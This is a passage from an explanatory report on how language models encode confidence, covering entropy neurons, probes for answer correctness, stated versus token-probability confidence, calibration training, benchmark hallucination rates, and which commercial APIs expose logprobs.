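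The same neuron has a larger effect on repeated text. When the second half of a 200-token text repeats the first, GPT-2 Small can predict it by copying, and its entropy drops sharply. Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation during the repeat at its average from the first half, and the entropy fell by up to a further 70%. With repeated phrases in ordinary text, the drop was up to 20%. Disabling the attention heads that find the earlier copy also made the neuron less active, so it appears to respond to the copying. Raising the entropy during copying is sensible, since the second "Mr." in a document may introduce a different person from the first.

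*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports the mechanism with a different experiment. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating three of these neurons together lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In versions of the model without layer normalisation, ablating the same neurons had almost no effect on the loss. Losing the use of these neurons explains only part of those versions' overconfidence.

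Entropy neurons do more than adjust the temperature. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that removing them made models rely more on information in the prompt and less on facts learned in training. The shifts were small, with scores of 2 to 6% across four models. Adjusting the temperature alone couldn't cause these shifts, because multiplying every logit by the same number doesn't change which token is most likely.

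*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the overconfidence that follows post-training, because it found that base and post-trained models have mostly the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. But this evidence concerns the neurons' weights, and the same neuron could be less active after post-training.

### Token frequency neurons

When the context gives little guidance, a model can reasonably predict that common tokens are more likely than rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues tested whether Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, does this. The higher the entropy of its output distribution, the closer the distribution tended to be to the overall token frequencies in that text.

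They also found neurons that move the distribution towards or away from those frequencies. Such a neuron changes each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency f:

new zᵢ = old zᵢ + c × log fᵢ

Suppose "the" is 10,000 times as common as "Canberra". With c = 0.1, the probability of "the" relative to "Canberra" rises by a factor of 10,000^0.1, or about 2.5. Unlike a change in temperature, this can change which token is most probable.

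The ablation test was similar to the one for entropy neurons. For five selected neurons, ablation affected the loss much less when the researchers kept the logits from moving along the frequency direction.

One of these neurons suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet surprisingly brings the distribution closer to the true frequencies. This is probably because the model otherwise gives common tokens more probability than their frequency justifies.

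These experiments tested mostly small models on predicting ordinary text. Stolfo and colleagues did not test question answering, and they expect other components to regulate confidence as well.

### Features for known and unknown names

Researchers have found parts of the network that track whether the model recognises the subject of a factual question. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction, called a feature, is active on only some texts.

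In one study, Gemma 2 models completed facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. In the middle layers, some features were active almost exclusively for known names of all four types, and others almost exclusively for unknown ones. The best "unknown" feature was active for the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film *20 Angry Men*, while the best "known" feature was active for *12 Angry Men*.

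The researchers then changed these features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown names:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Strengthen the "unknown" feature | Declined almost every question |
| Strengthen the "known" feature | Declined slightly less often |
| Remove the "unknown" direction from the model's weights | Declined much less often |

Strengthening the "unknown" feature also made the model decline a question about a famous player, and strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. Random features of the same strength served as a control. But the added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state, so the experiment is better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they do in normal use. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

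Part of the mechanism is a set of attention heads in later layers that move facts from the position of the name to the end of the question. These heads attend less to unknown names than to known ones, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names. The features came from the base model but also controlled refusals in the chat model, so post-training seems to have reused an existing mechanism.

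Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Features associated with "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. If the question is about someone the model knows, such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features. If it is about Michael Batkin, whom the model doesn't know, they stay active, and the model apologises and declines to answer.

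When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Claude named an apparently random sport, such as chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be strong to work. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also chose their examples from the prompts where their method worked, about a quarter of those they tried.

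Recognition can go wrong, as when Claude was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, apparently because the name was familiar, and weakening them enough made Claude decline to answer.

The first token of a response often determines whether the model answers or declines, so a high probability there may reflect only that the model recognises the name in the question.

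### Probes for correctness

The last hidden state contains at least as much information as the output distribution, and may well contain more. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) found that more neurons tend to be active when entropy is higher, but that responses with similar patterns of active neurons can have quite different entropies. Researchers train probes on labelled answers to find out whether the additional information concerns correctness.

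A linear probe computes

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is a hidden state and training sets the weights w and the constant b. This is Platt scaling with a vector of thousands of numbers in place of a single score.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested such probes on four Mistral and Llama models and ten datasets. The models answered freely, and another model located the exact answer tokens, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUROCs for three datasets. Winobias tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to.

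| Score | Mistral-7B: TriviaQA | Winobias | Maths | Llama-3-8B: TriviaQA | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

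Probing the exact answer beat the output-based score every time, by 0.04 to 0.39. But at the last token of the response, the probe did worse than the output-based score for Mistral on TriviaQA and for Llama on maths.

The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled answers from the same dataset, while the output-based score used no labels. A classifier trained on several features of the output distribution would have been a fairer baseline.

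Orgad and colleagues also had each model answer the same question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. Accuracy hardly improved on questions that Mistral usually got right, but it rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model did not favor the right answer, such as those where right and wrong answers were about equally common. In these cases, the model's hidden states distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its outputs did.

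Orgad and colleagues trained probes to identify different patterns of error. AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that produced many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model mostly gave the same wrong answer. Token probabilities and semantic entropy are also worse at detecting repeated mistakes.

### Semantic entropy probes

Training a probe for correctness requires right-or-wrong labels. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Semantic Entropy Probes* by training probes to predict semantic entropy instead. For each question, they saved a hidden state from one greedy answer, then sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and computed their semantic entropy. They split the questions into high and low entropy and trained a linear probe to predict the group from the hidden state, so the trained probe needs only one answer to a new question.

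The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95. They worked nearly as well on the hidden state just before the answer began, so a system could decline a question before generating an answer.

Semantic entropy probes and correctness probes were similarly good at detecting wrong answers on the datasets they were trained on, where the average difference was at most 2.8 points of AUROC in either direction. On datasets that neither had seen, the semantic entropy probes were ahead by 2.2 to 10.5 points on average, depending on the model. This may be because semantic entropy is a property of the model itself, while a correctness probe may learn which subjects in its training data are easy.

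The probes performed worse than semantic entropy itself and the average token logprobs, both computed from ten sampled answers. They approximate semantic entropy with less computation, and they are not trained to find errors that it misses.

Some of the probes' success also has a trivial explanation. Many questions in BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, are yes-or-no, so their answers have few possible meanings and tend to have low entropy. A probe for one Llama 2 model could get a high AUROC there just by recognising the question type. In a more reassuring experiment, adding a passage that contained the answer to each TriviaQA question raised that model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it was not trained on questions with passages.

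### Intermediate layers and tool calls

Many systems let a model call tools, such as a search engine or a program that deletes files, and a wrong call can be costly. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, estimate whether a call is correct by looking at how the model arrived at it:

1. Multiply the hidden states of each intermediate layer by the output matrix, as if that layer were the last, and take the most probable tokens.
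2. Measure how similar each layer's text is to the final tool call.
3. Give these similarities and the product of the call's token probabilities to a small classifier trained on 1,500 labelled calls.

A prediction that forms gradually over the later layers may be more reliable than one that changes sharply at the end, even if both have the same final probability.

They tested the method on 750 calls to 50 tools. A correct call earned 1 point and a wrong one lost points, and the penalty determined the confidence threshold for making a call. The table compares three confidence scores: the raw product of token probabilities, the same product recalibrated on the labelled calls, and the best version of the new method. ECE is a smoothed version without bins, and points per call are averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

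| Model | ECE: raw | ECE: recalibrated | ECE: layers added | Points: raw | Points: recalibrated | Points: layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.184 | 0.039 | 0.040 | about 0 | 0.118 | 0.144 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.229 | 0.032 | 0.032 | −0.127 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.312 | 0.027 | 0.041 | −0.458 | 0.057 | 0.095 |

Most of the improvement came from recalibration, which needs only the output probabilities and some labels. Using the intermediate layers improved the choice of which calls to make, especially when the penalty for mistakes was high, but did not improve calibration further. When the penalty was low, all the scores led to similar results because making nearly every call was close to optimal.

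The raw token probability was still the classifier's most important input, about three times as important as any single layer in the best version. For two of the models, a simpler version of the classifier did better with the token probability alone than with all the layers and no token probability. On tools missing from the training data, the method did only about as well as recalibration. With 150 or fewer labelled calls, it did worse than recalibration.

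### Transfer to other datasets

Probes often lose their advantage on other unfamiliar tasks, as they do on new tools. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the others. The probes usually did better than chance, but they rarely beat the lowest token score in the exact answer, which needs no training. When they did, the training and test tasks were mostly similar, such as two sets of factual questions.

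Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Correctness Is a Direction*. Using 50 labelled questions, they subtracted the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right answers, then scored new answers by how far they lay in that direction. This score detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for logprobs. In two of three small models, the directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions were nearly at right angles to one another, so a probe that measures position along one gets almost no information about the others. The paper is also listed under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which is a reason for caution about the method's advantage over logprobs.

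Within a single dataset, recent results look much stronger. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA and at least 0.997 on HaluEval, a set of questions with right and invented answers. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) reached 0.952 with a linear probe on matched pairs. When they removed a single direction from the hidden states, detection fell to chance.

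Figures this high probably depend partly on the use of ready-made answers. If a person wrote the test's wrong answers, a probe may learn to recognise their style, which would not help it detect a model's own mistakes.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to rule out such shortcuts using models' own answers. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was the right verdict. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so the length or style of an answer alone gave no clue. All the probes learned from TriviaQA only, and the AUROCs were:

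| Model | Test set | Ordinary probe | Controlled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | TriviaQA | 0.769 | 0.759 |
| | HaluEval | 0.654 | 0.745 |
| | PopQA | 0.541 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.687 |
| | HaluEval | 0.694 | 0.710 |
| | PopQA | 0.642 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.615 | 0.732 |
| | HaluEval | 0.607 | 0.678 |
| | PopQA | 0.585 | 0.573 |

For Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probe was better on TriviaQA and worse everywhere else, as one would expect if it had learned shortcuts specific to that dataset. The two kinds of probe also used hidden states from different token positions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

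Even the controlled probes were only moderately useful on new datasets. First-token confidence had an AUROC of 0.875 on PopQA in Gabriel and Wang's test. Gabriel and Wang used larger models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the result is still a good reason to try output probabilities before training a probe.

Bhandari and colleagues also found that small neural networks beat linear probes by 0.05 to 0.10 on TriviaQA, which seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding of a single direction. The labels may explain much of the gap, because each label depends on the combination of the answer's correctness and the added word. A linear probe can't compute that combination unless the model has already computed it.

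### What a probe result proves

A successful probe shows that someone with labelled examples can predict correctness from the hidden states, but the model may not have assessed its answer.

The prediction may reflect only how hard the question is. In Orgad and colleagues' test, the probe at the end of the question had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.82 before the model had written anything, so it could not have depended on which answer the model went on to give. A probe like this is useful for sending hard questions elsewhere, but it can't choose between two answers to the same question. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) predicts correctness from a few neurons before the response begins, and includes a simple check for difficulty. On average, the neurons predicted correctness better than either question length or next-token probability. Length is a crude measure of difficulty,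 however, so this rules out only the simplest explanation based on difficulty.

A probe may also detect something that any capable reader could find in the text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects unsupported statements from the hidden states of a different model that only reads the response. This method needs no access to the model that wrote the response, and it shows that good detection doesn't have to depend on a model's knowledge of itself. However, the test responses were based on supplied documents, and a second model has less evidence to use when the first answers from memory.

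*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If so, a probe of those states could have trouble distinguishing a right answer from a wrong one built from familiar associations, such as a famous paper attributed to the wrong researcher.

Finally, the model may not use the information that a probe finds. Researchers can test this by changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes. Changing the known-name and unknown-name features altered whether models answered. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes detected hallucinations, but shifting the hidden states along the detected direction did not correct them. A different kind of shift might have worked, but this result suggests that a direction that predicts errors can help flag answers even if shifting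 along it doesn't fix them.

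## How the spread compares with what the model says about its confidence

Only people with access to a model's output probabilities and hidden states can use them, but anyone can ask the model how sure it is and get a reply such as "I am 90% sure". This reply is called stated confidence, and the model generates it token by token, like the rest of its text.

### A number written as text

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" with a probability of 0.84, and the prompt then asks for its confidence as a percentage. The model gives "90" a probability of 0.6, "80" 0.3 and "95" 0.1, and it writes "90". The 0.6 is the probability of writing "90". A model that wrote "90" with a probability of 0.999 would give the same number more consistently if asked again, but "Canberra" would be no more likely to be right.

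The written number doesn't have to match the 0.84. The software adds only the chosen token to the text, not its probability. The number can still depend on the answer's distribution, because attention heads bring in information from the hidden states at earlier positions. Whether the network uses that information depends on its training. A base model trained with log loss learns how often people write "90% sure" in a given context, which depends more on the writers' habits than on the model's accuracy. Scoring-rule rewards, such as the one Damani and colleagues used, train the number directly, but most models' developers have not described using such training.

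### Conflicting comparisons

The best-known early comparison favoured stated confidence. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked the assistants of the time for an answer and the probability that it was correct. The stated probabilities were generally better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, which the researchers estimated by sampling, and often had half the expected calibration error (ECE). However, all the models had been through post-training, which had already damaged the calibration of GPT-4's token probabilities, so the comparison used a weakened baseline.

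Later results were mixed. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Ni and colleagues in which token probabilities were better on less common questions, and another by Xiong and colleagues in which agreement among sampled answers beat stated confidence. Damani and colleagues' experiment included a model trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Its stated confidence ranked its answers no better than chance, while its answer-token probabilities ranked them fairly well.

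Kim and Kang suspected that part of the disagreement came from how researchers measure the two scores. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, which gives 20 combinations. Each model wrote a short guess and a probability from 0 to 1 in a single response. The researchers then kept the answer, the stated number and the right-or-wrong label fixed, and recomputed the length-normalised probability of the same answer after different prompts. The averages were:

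| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the question alone | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranks answers better than the first kind of token probability but worse than the second. AUROC changed in the same direction in all 20 combinations. Since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, the prompt must have changed how the scores ranked the answers.

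The average token probability changed even more, although its two ECE figures are nearly identical. After the question alone, it was 0.149, and it was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt, it was 0.732, and it was above accuracy in all 20. Which of the two is better calibrated therefore depends on how hard the questions are, because a score near 0.15 looks well calibrated on questions that a model mostly gets wrong, whatever the reason for the low score.

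The wording of the instruction caused most of the shift. Moving the word "Answer:" from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's reply made little difference, but adding an instruction to give only a short guess made a large difference, even without a request for a probability. This is probably because different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. A chat model given only a question may begin with a full sentence, so "Canberra" gets little probability as the first word even if every likely reply names Canberra.

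Other choices also affected the difference between stated confidence and token probability. The next table shows the average effect of each. Where there are two figures, the first is for token probabilities read after the question alone and the second is for those read after the original prompt.

| Choice | Change in the ECE difference | Change in the AUROC difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt before the answer | 0.287 | 0.189 |
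| Strict or lenient grading of answers | 0.181 / 0.005 | 0.033 / 0.027 |
| Geometric mean or first token only | 0.054 / 0.060 | 0.070 / 0.026 |
| Formula for calibration error | at most 0.027 | does not apply |

With the question alone as the prompt, the two scores differed by an average of 0.304 in ECE and 0.145 in AUROC. The choice of prompt can therefore matter as much as the choice between the two kinds of confidence. Under each measure, changing the prompt changed which score was better in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases where the difference was statistically clear with both prompts. Models with up to 72 billion parameters showed the same shift. When the models chose a lettered option instead of writing an answer, the shift in AUROC was small and the better score never changed.

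Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt is a neutral baseline. If a system uses a model's confidence to decide whether to show its answer, they recommend reading the token probability after the prompt that produced the answer. In that setting, token probability beat stated confidence on both average measures, at least for these small models answering without reasoning. A threshold chosen for answers produced under that prompt should not be used on other answers. After the confidence prompt, for example, an answer the model had generated under that prompt scored 0.187 higher than its answer to the same question under a different prompt.

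### What the stated number responds to

Kim and Kang also supplied the answers themselves and let the model write only the probability. Replacing one accepted form of a correct trivia answer with the dataset's standard form raised stated confidence by 0.114. Replacing another model's plausible wrong answer with the right one raised it by only 0.056. The model stated the same confidence for both answers in 46% of these right-wrong pairs, and higher confidence for the wrong answer in 22%.

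When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the right one. The prompt did not identify who wrote the answer, so this result can be explained without assuming that the model favors answers because they are its own. A model may simply tend to give high confidence to answers it is likely to produce. Stated confidence would then be related to the output distribution, but only loosely.

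Translation is a harder test, because a sentence has many correct versions and an error may affect only one word. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) used translations from English into five languages, with the errors marked by people. Two older models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, rated the words of their own translations without being told that the translations were theirs. In one method they gave each word a number from 0 to 1, and in another they gave it one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain".

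The table compares these ratings with the probability and entropy at each token. F1 combines the share of real errors a method finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Signal | F1: Aya23 | F1: Llama3-70B | ECE: Aya23 | ECE: Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Number for each word | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
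| Label for each word | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Random warnings | 0.04 | 0.06 | | |

All the methods were better than random warnings, but none was good. Entropy's low ECE is not strong evidence in its favor, because the scores for random warnings imply that only about one token in twenty was wrong, and a confidence signal that is high almost everywhere will then be well calibrated. The models' stated ratings were all multiples of 0.1, and nearly all of Aya23's word ratings were multiples of 0.2, so many words had the same rating.

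The two kinds of signal hardly agreed. The closest pair, word ratings and entropy in Llama3-70B, had an average rank correlation of 0.17, where 1 would mean the same ranking. If two signals find errors about equally well but flag different words, combining them might find more errors than either alone.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Because models' stated confidence is often poor, researchers have tried to train them to judge themselves. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, asked what a model learns from this training. They had ten small open-weight models answer multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without reasoning.

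On multiple-choice questions, a model's accuracy and output consistency can be computed exactly from its output distribution. Its accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the correct option. Its output consistency is the negentropy of its distribution over the M options, 1 − H / log M, where H is the entropy. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

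Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its chance of answering correctly. The correlation between these numbers and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They then trained a small set of extra weights, together with a probe on the last hidden state, to predict the original model's accuracy before it answered. The correlation rose to 0.73 on test questions about topics not in the training set. Some of the gain may come from using a probe's output instead of a written number.

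The predictions followed different signals on different questions. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was high on questions the model reliably got right and also on many that it reliably got wrong. It never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, although the model's accuracy on many questions was far lower. On arithmetic, the correlation was higher with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

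Yax and colleagues suspected that this was related to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test set contained sums whose difficulty fell between levels the model had trained on, whereas the medical test set covered separate specialities such as ophthalmology. To check, they tested every trained model on all the subjects. The last column is the correlation with accuracy minus the correlation with consistency, so a negative number means that confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

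| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Science or medicine | −0.14 |
| Science or medicine | All subjects | −0.13 |

The same pattern held across more than 38,000 individual test questions. The further a question was in meaning from the training questions, the more the predicted confidence tended to match consistency rather than accuracy. During training, the predictions began to track consistency early and accuracy only later. When the researchers attached the probe to the middle of the network, its predictions still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy. This suggests that the model represents how concentrated its answers are well before it computes the logits.

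Yax and colleagues compare the two signals to first-person and third-person knowledge. A model can detect how settled its answer is on any question, but it can detect that settled answers about a particular subject tend to be wrong only if it has learned from its results on that subject, as an outside observer would. This may also be why probes for correctness do well on the dataset they were trained on and lose much of their advantage on others.

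The consequence for confident errors follows from a short calculation. Suppose the model gives one option 0.97 on many unfamiliar questions, and that option is right on 80% of them. If nothing inside the model separates the right cases from the wrong ones, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average accuracy:

0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.78

A prediction of 0.78 for all of these questions is calibrated, but it is far too high for the fifth that were answered wrongly. Better calibration training would not change that. To catch such errors, a user needs labelled answers from the same subject or evidence from outside the model, such as a source document or a second model.

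*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* covers only small models that recall facts without reasoning, so a model that works through a problem might detect an error that these models could not. The paper also doesn't rule out predicting accuracy on distant questions, where the correlation with accuracy was often substantial because consistent answers are usually right.

### Training stated confidence to match sampled answers

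If consistency is the signal that carries over to new subjects, one option is to train for it. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state the uncertainty that a sampling method would have measured, so users get the estimate without generating the samples.

They first sampled several answers to each training question and converted them into vectors that represent their meaning. From the similarities between the vectors they computed the von Neumann entropy:

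H = −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ

The λs are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, scaled to add up to 1. If all the answers mean the same thing, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is zero. If ten answers split evenly into two unrelated meanings, two eigenvalues are 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit, the same as semantic entropy. Unlike semantic entropy, this measure accounts for answers that are partly similar.

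Entropy isn't a probability, so the researchers used Platt scaling and right-or-wrong labels to turn it into an estimated chance of error, t. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning to read a question and a finished answer, reason about its uncertainty and write its own estimate, u. The reward was

R = 1 − max(0.05, |u − t|)

With a target of 0.30, writing 0.40 scores 0.90, and writing anything from 0.25 to 0.35 scores the maximum of 0.95. The training can't make the answers worse, because the answer is already fixed at this stage and the extra weights are switched on only to estimate uncertainty.

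The researchers trained the model on two sets of trivia questions and tested it on new trivia and on the maths problems in GSM8K. For comparison, they trained another version with a Brier-score reward based on whether each answer was right.

| Version | Trivia: ECE | Trivia: AUROC | GSM8K: ECE | GSM8K: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.0% | 0.52 | 32.2% | 0.54 |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 34.2% | 0.66 | 22.3% | 0.62 |
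| Brier reward | 15.7% | 0.83 | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| Sampled-entropy reward | 7.2% | 0.82 | 3.2% | 0.67 |

Both rewards greatly improved the ranking of trivia answers, by almost the same amount. The sampled-entropy reward was better only in calibration. One possible reason is that it gives every question a graded target instead of just right or wrong. Another is the training algorithm, GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO pushes predictions of random outcomes towards the extremes because it divides by the standard deviation, and a fixed target for each question should avoid this.

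The 3.2% on GSM8K is striking but comes from one model and one new dataset. An AUROC of 0.67 is modest, so the stated confidence may have been roughly right on average without separating right answers from wrong ones very well. The reward also trains the model to state high confidence in a wrong answer when every sample gives that answer, because the entropy is then zero.

### How often models guess

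A model also reveals something about its confidence by answering or declining. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test of this for the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

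This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't get right. The late 2026 figures differ enormously between leading models:

| Model | Setting | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum effort | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum effort | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High effort | 11% |
| LFM3-1.7B | | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium effort | 4% |
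| Gemini 4 Argon | High effort | 4% |

The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the 11% from Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the model's launch. The Claude figure is calculated from Fable 5.2's results. The model answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score (right minus wrong) of 67, so it answered about 12% wrong, out of the 21% it didn't get right. Because of rounding, the true rate could be from 51% to 63%.

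A model can have a high rate even when most of its answers are right. Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test, and if it declined all the remaining questions, about 87% of the answers it gave were right. A weak model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question it would otherwise get wrong, which may be why LFM3-1.7B, with under 2 billion parameters, has a lower rate than much larger models.

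These rates don't measure the output distribution, because the test records only what the model wrote. Whether a model answers depends on both its confidence and how much confidence it requires. If two models each give their best answer a probability of 0.4, one might answer and the other decline because their developers rewarded guessing differently. The word "guess" can also mislead, because a wrong answer with a probability of 0.99 counts the same as one with 0.3, though only the second would look like a guess to someone who could see the probabilities.

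Changes between versions are equally hard to interpret. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate on the earlier version of the test had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The newer model may be better at identifying questions it would get wrong, or it may just decline more often. To tell which, an evaluator would need a confidence score for each question, including the ones the model declined, and would have to compare the models' error rates when both answer the same share of questions.

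## What AI companies expose and why they withhold the rest

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it, and compute a confidence score for every answer. For the leading commercial models, an evaluator depends on what the company's programming interface (API) returns, which in December 2026 is usually only text.

### Who can read the distribution

| User | What they can read |
|---|---|
| People using a chat app | The text of the answer |
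| Developers using OpenAI's models | No logprobs while the model reasons, and apparently some when reasoning is off |
| Developers using Google's Gemini | Up to 20 tokens per position on Gemini 2.5, but apparently nothing on the 3.X models |
| Developers using Anthropic's Claude | Traditionally only text |
| Users of open-weight models | The whole distribution at every token, and the hidden states |

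Google introduced logprobs for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, and Dong recommended them to developers as "a direct measure of the model's confidence". Logprobs also worked at first on the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Then the same requests began to fail with a message that the model didn't support logprobs, as users reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum.

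In another thread on the same forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked whether their absence from 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash was a bug or a decision. Someone replied that this was "WAI" (working as intended) and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models". The wording sounds like a Google employee's, but nothing confirms that, and the reply doesn't cover Gemini 4.

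According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the logprob settings from any request with reasoning on. They can't turn reasoning off for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those models never return logprobs. They can turn it off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that these models can return logprobs when reasoning is off. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2.

Logprobs that a company officially offers may not be fully available in practice. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. All four returned the logprob of the chosen token, but requests for two or more of the most probable tokens caused a server error on every model except GPT-5.1. Another user later got the top 20 tokens from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4 mini. The logprobs of the chosen tokens are enough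 to compute a length-normalised probability, but margins, entropies and first-token confidence also require those of the alternatives.

Anthropic's API has historically had no logprob option, though the current documentation may differ. Open-weight models have no such restriction. *Build your own decision model* (Tahir, 2026) uses a short Python program to read answer probabilities from a small Qwen3 model.

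One developer wrote in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that their team had used logprobs to judge answers based on retrieved documents, but had to stop when it moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. Such a team can still sample several answers and measure how well they agree. But OpenAI also rejects the temperature setting while a model reasons, so the team can't control how varied the samples are.

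### Why companies might withhold probabilities

Neither OpenAI's guide nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason, so the explanations below are all inferences from what the companies do.

#### Protection against copying

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher's text contains only the tokens it produced, while its output probabilities also show how likely the alternatives were. A company may not want to give competitors such detailed training material.

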